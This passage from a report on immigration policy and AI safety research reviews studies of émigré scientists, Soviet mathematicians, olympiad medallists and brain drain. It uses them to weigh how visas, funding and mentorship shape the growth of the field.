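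Nearly all the growth came from newcomers to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166. Established American inventors didn't become more productive. The émigrés' co-inventors became especially active after 1940, and the co-inventors' own collaborators were still patenting more in the 1960s. So a few senior scientists drew many others into their subjects, but it took years.

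### Mathematicians who left the Soviet Union

The arrival of Soviet mathematicians had a less favorable result. Until the Soviet Union collapsed, they worked almost isolated from the West and developed different specialities. In the late 1980s they published 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every one in statistics. More than 1,000 then emigrated, about 30% to the United States, according to NBER's 2012 summary of the research.

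In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compared Americans who worked on the Soviets' strongest subjects with those who didn't. Those who faced new competition from Soviet émigrés published less and were less likely to write a paper of outstanding importance. The weaker mathematicians among them more often moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no sign that American mathematics as a whole had grown much.

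The effect on students was mixed too. Students with an émigré supervisor later published more than others at the same university. But students whose American supervisors worked on Soviet specialities did worse, and their losses outweighed the gains.

Borjas and Doran attribute this to the limited number of university posts and journal pages. A brilliant new colleague brings new ideas, but may also take a job or journal space that someone else would have had. Mathematicians in countries that received few émigrés still faced more competition for space in international journals, because Soviet mathematicians who stayed at home could now publish in them.

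The two studies of scientists conflict less than they seem to. Moser and colleagues also found no benefit for Americans already in a field, and their positive result comes from people who joined later. Unlike professorships, patents also aren't limited to a fixed number. A field gains a lot from immigration when it has room for the people the immigrants attract.

### Whether posts and mentors can grow

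AI safety researchers have plenty of room to publish. The three main machine learning conferences accepted more than four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. Philanthropic funding for research positions is also growing quickly. The time of people who can supervise others is scarcer, so it matters a great deal who gets the visas.

Suppose a field has 100 mentors who each supervise three juniors and can't take a fourth without supervising everyone less well.

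| Who arrives from abroad | New funding | Researchers added to the field |
|---|---|---|
| 30 juniors | None | None |
| 30 juniors | 30 junior posts | 30, but all the juniors get less supervision |
| 10 mentors | None | None |
| 10 mentors | 10 senior and 30 junior posts | 40 |

Where the table lists "none", the newcomers take posts that other people would have had. The field may still benefit if the newcomers are better at the work, and a programme that can recruit worldwide should find better people. But the Soviet mathematicians were experienced and several evidently taught well, and without more posts their arrival still mostly changed who did the research.

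In the last row, all 30 juniors can be local. A visa for one experienced researcher then creates three training places, provided a funder pays for them and the researcher wants to supervise. Funders who help a senior researcher immigrate should therefore offer money for juniors at the same time. Visas for juniors are most useful to fellowships that have mentors available but can't find enough good applicants, which seems true of some policy programmes.

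A government institute with a fixed budget is in the same position as the mathematics departments. If CAISI could hire foreigners but its budget stayed the same, each foreign hire would fill a post that would otherwise go to an American.

### Where AI researchers study and work

AI researchers already move between countries often. The think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference. In its 2022 sample, 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. In 2019, the shares working in each country were 59% and 11%.

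Most foreign researchers who settle in America seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reported in 2025 that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did. National Science Foundation surveys have found that about 70% of foreign science and engineering doctoral graduates are in the country five years later. China's growing share therefore probably comes more from people who never left, or who returned soon after their studies, than from established researchers going home. Nearly all of this evidence predates the visa fees and restrictions of 2025 and 2026, so it may be a poor guide to what new graduates will do.

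It is harder to tell whether moving makes someone a better researcher. In *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Gaulé and Smith (2021) studied medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The medals provide a measure of talent from before anyone emigrated. Medallists who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who moved to other countries, even after allowing for their teenage results.

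ITIF's *Skilled Migrants to the U.S. Are Up To Six Times More Productive* (2021) reports that the research by Agarwal and colleagues covered more than 2,200 medallists from over 100 countries. It says the migrants were compared with medallists who stayed at home, but Agarwal and colleagues summarise the comparison differently.

A sixfold gap is almost certainly too large to be the effect of the move alone. Two 18-year-olds with the same medal can develop very differently by 22, and American graduate schools choose the stronger one. Ambitious people may also try hardest to get there. No lottery decided which medallists could go, so this evidence is weaker than that from H-1B visas or the German dismissals. Still, good supervisors, colleagues and equipment surely account for some of the gap.

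Many of these people stay home because they can't afford to study abroad. Among Olympiad participants from developing countries, 66% dreamed of studying in the United States but only 25% did, according to Cato Institute's *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*. The brief estimates that paying for the most talented foreigners to study could raise the worldwide scientific output of future cohorts by 42%. If part of the productivity gap comes from who moves, that projection is also too high. It is still a good reason for AI safety charities to offer scholarships to foreign students as well as lobby for visas, since a visa doesn't help someone who can't pay the fees.

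### What the home country loses

Germany after 1933 is a well-studied case of brain drain, the emigration of skilled people. Moser and colleagues summarise separate work by Waldinger, which found that doctoral students in departments that lost professors did worse in their later careers. The departments also published less for a long time, mainly because they hired weaker replacements. The colleagues who remained were about as productive as before.

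Dismissing so many professors at once is much more drastic than ordinary emigration, but the German evidence suggests that emigration would do the most harm in countries with few supervisors. Losing one of 200 people who can supervise AI safety research would make little difference to a country, but losing one of three may end the training of several students and make it harder to attract a good successor. A charity that recruits an experienced researcher from such a country could pay for them to keep supervising students there by video, or fund a replacement.

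Emigrants can also help the country they left. They may return with skills and contacts, collaborate with former colleagues or persuade an employer to open an office there. Glennon cites several studies in which immigrants' connections helped companies expand in the immigrants' home countries. These benefits depend on people being able to travel. A researcher who fears that a trip home will cost the employer $100,000, or lead to questions from a suspicious government, will probably collaborate less.

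The benefits of AI safety work cross borders more than those of most industries. When an engineer leaves India to start a company in California, India loses jobs and taxes. If Kavya, the researcher in Bengaluru, leaves for Berkeley and publishes a better way to detect deception in AI models, Indian companies and officials can use it as easily as American ones. But India loses her teaching, her advice to its government and perhaps tests of how models behave in Indian languages. It may also lose the person who would have started its first large safety organisation.

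For the world as a whole, the country a researcher works in matters mainly because it affects what she can do. Suppose employing her would cost a charity $200,000 a year in Berkeley and $80,000 in Bengaluru. If the main constraint is money, she has to do 2.5 times as much useful work in Berkeley to justify the move. If the main constraint is a shortage of capable researchers, as several funders say, any substantial improvement in her work is worth the extra $120,000.

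Location matters more when the work isn't public. A company may allow only staff in certain offices to study its unreleased models, and an official has to work for a particular government. A move can also do harm if the researcher later joins a team that makes AI more powerful.

### Evidence from AI safety itself

None of these studies measures AI safety research, and most would be hard to repeat for such a small field. AI companies enter the H-1B lottery, and although pay now affects the odds, economists could still compare winners and losers in the same salary band. But public records don't show which of the companies' recruits work on safety.

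Fellowships could learn more from their own records. Some accepted fellows get their visas in time and others don't, often because of a backlog at one consulate or a rule that changed between the offer and the start date. Programmes could record what happened in each case and follow both groups for three years, comparing people of the same nationality whom mentors had rated equally. One cohort would be far too small, but ten programmes pooling five years of records might have enough people. They would need to include fellows who joined remotely, because the useful comparison for a funder is often between a fellow in Berkeley and a similar fellow mentored online at home.
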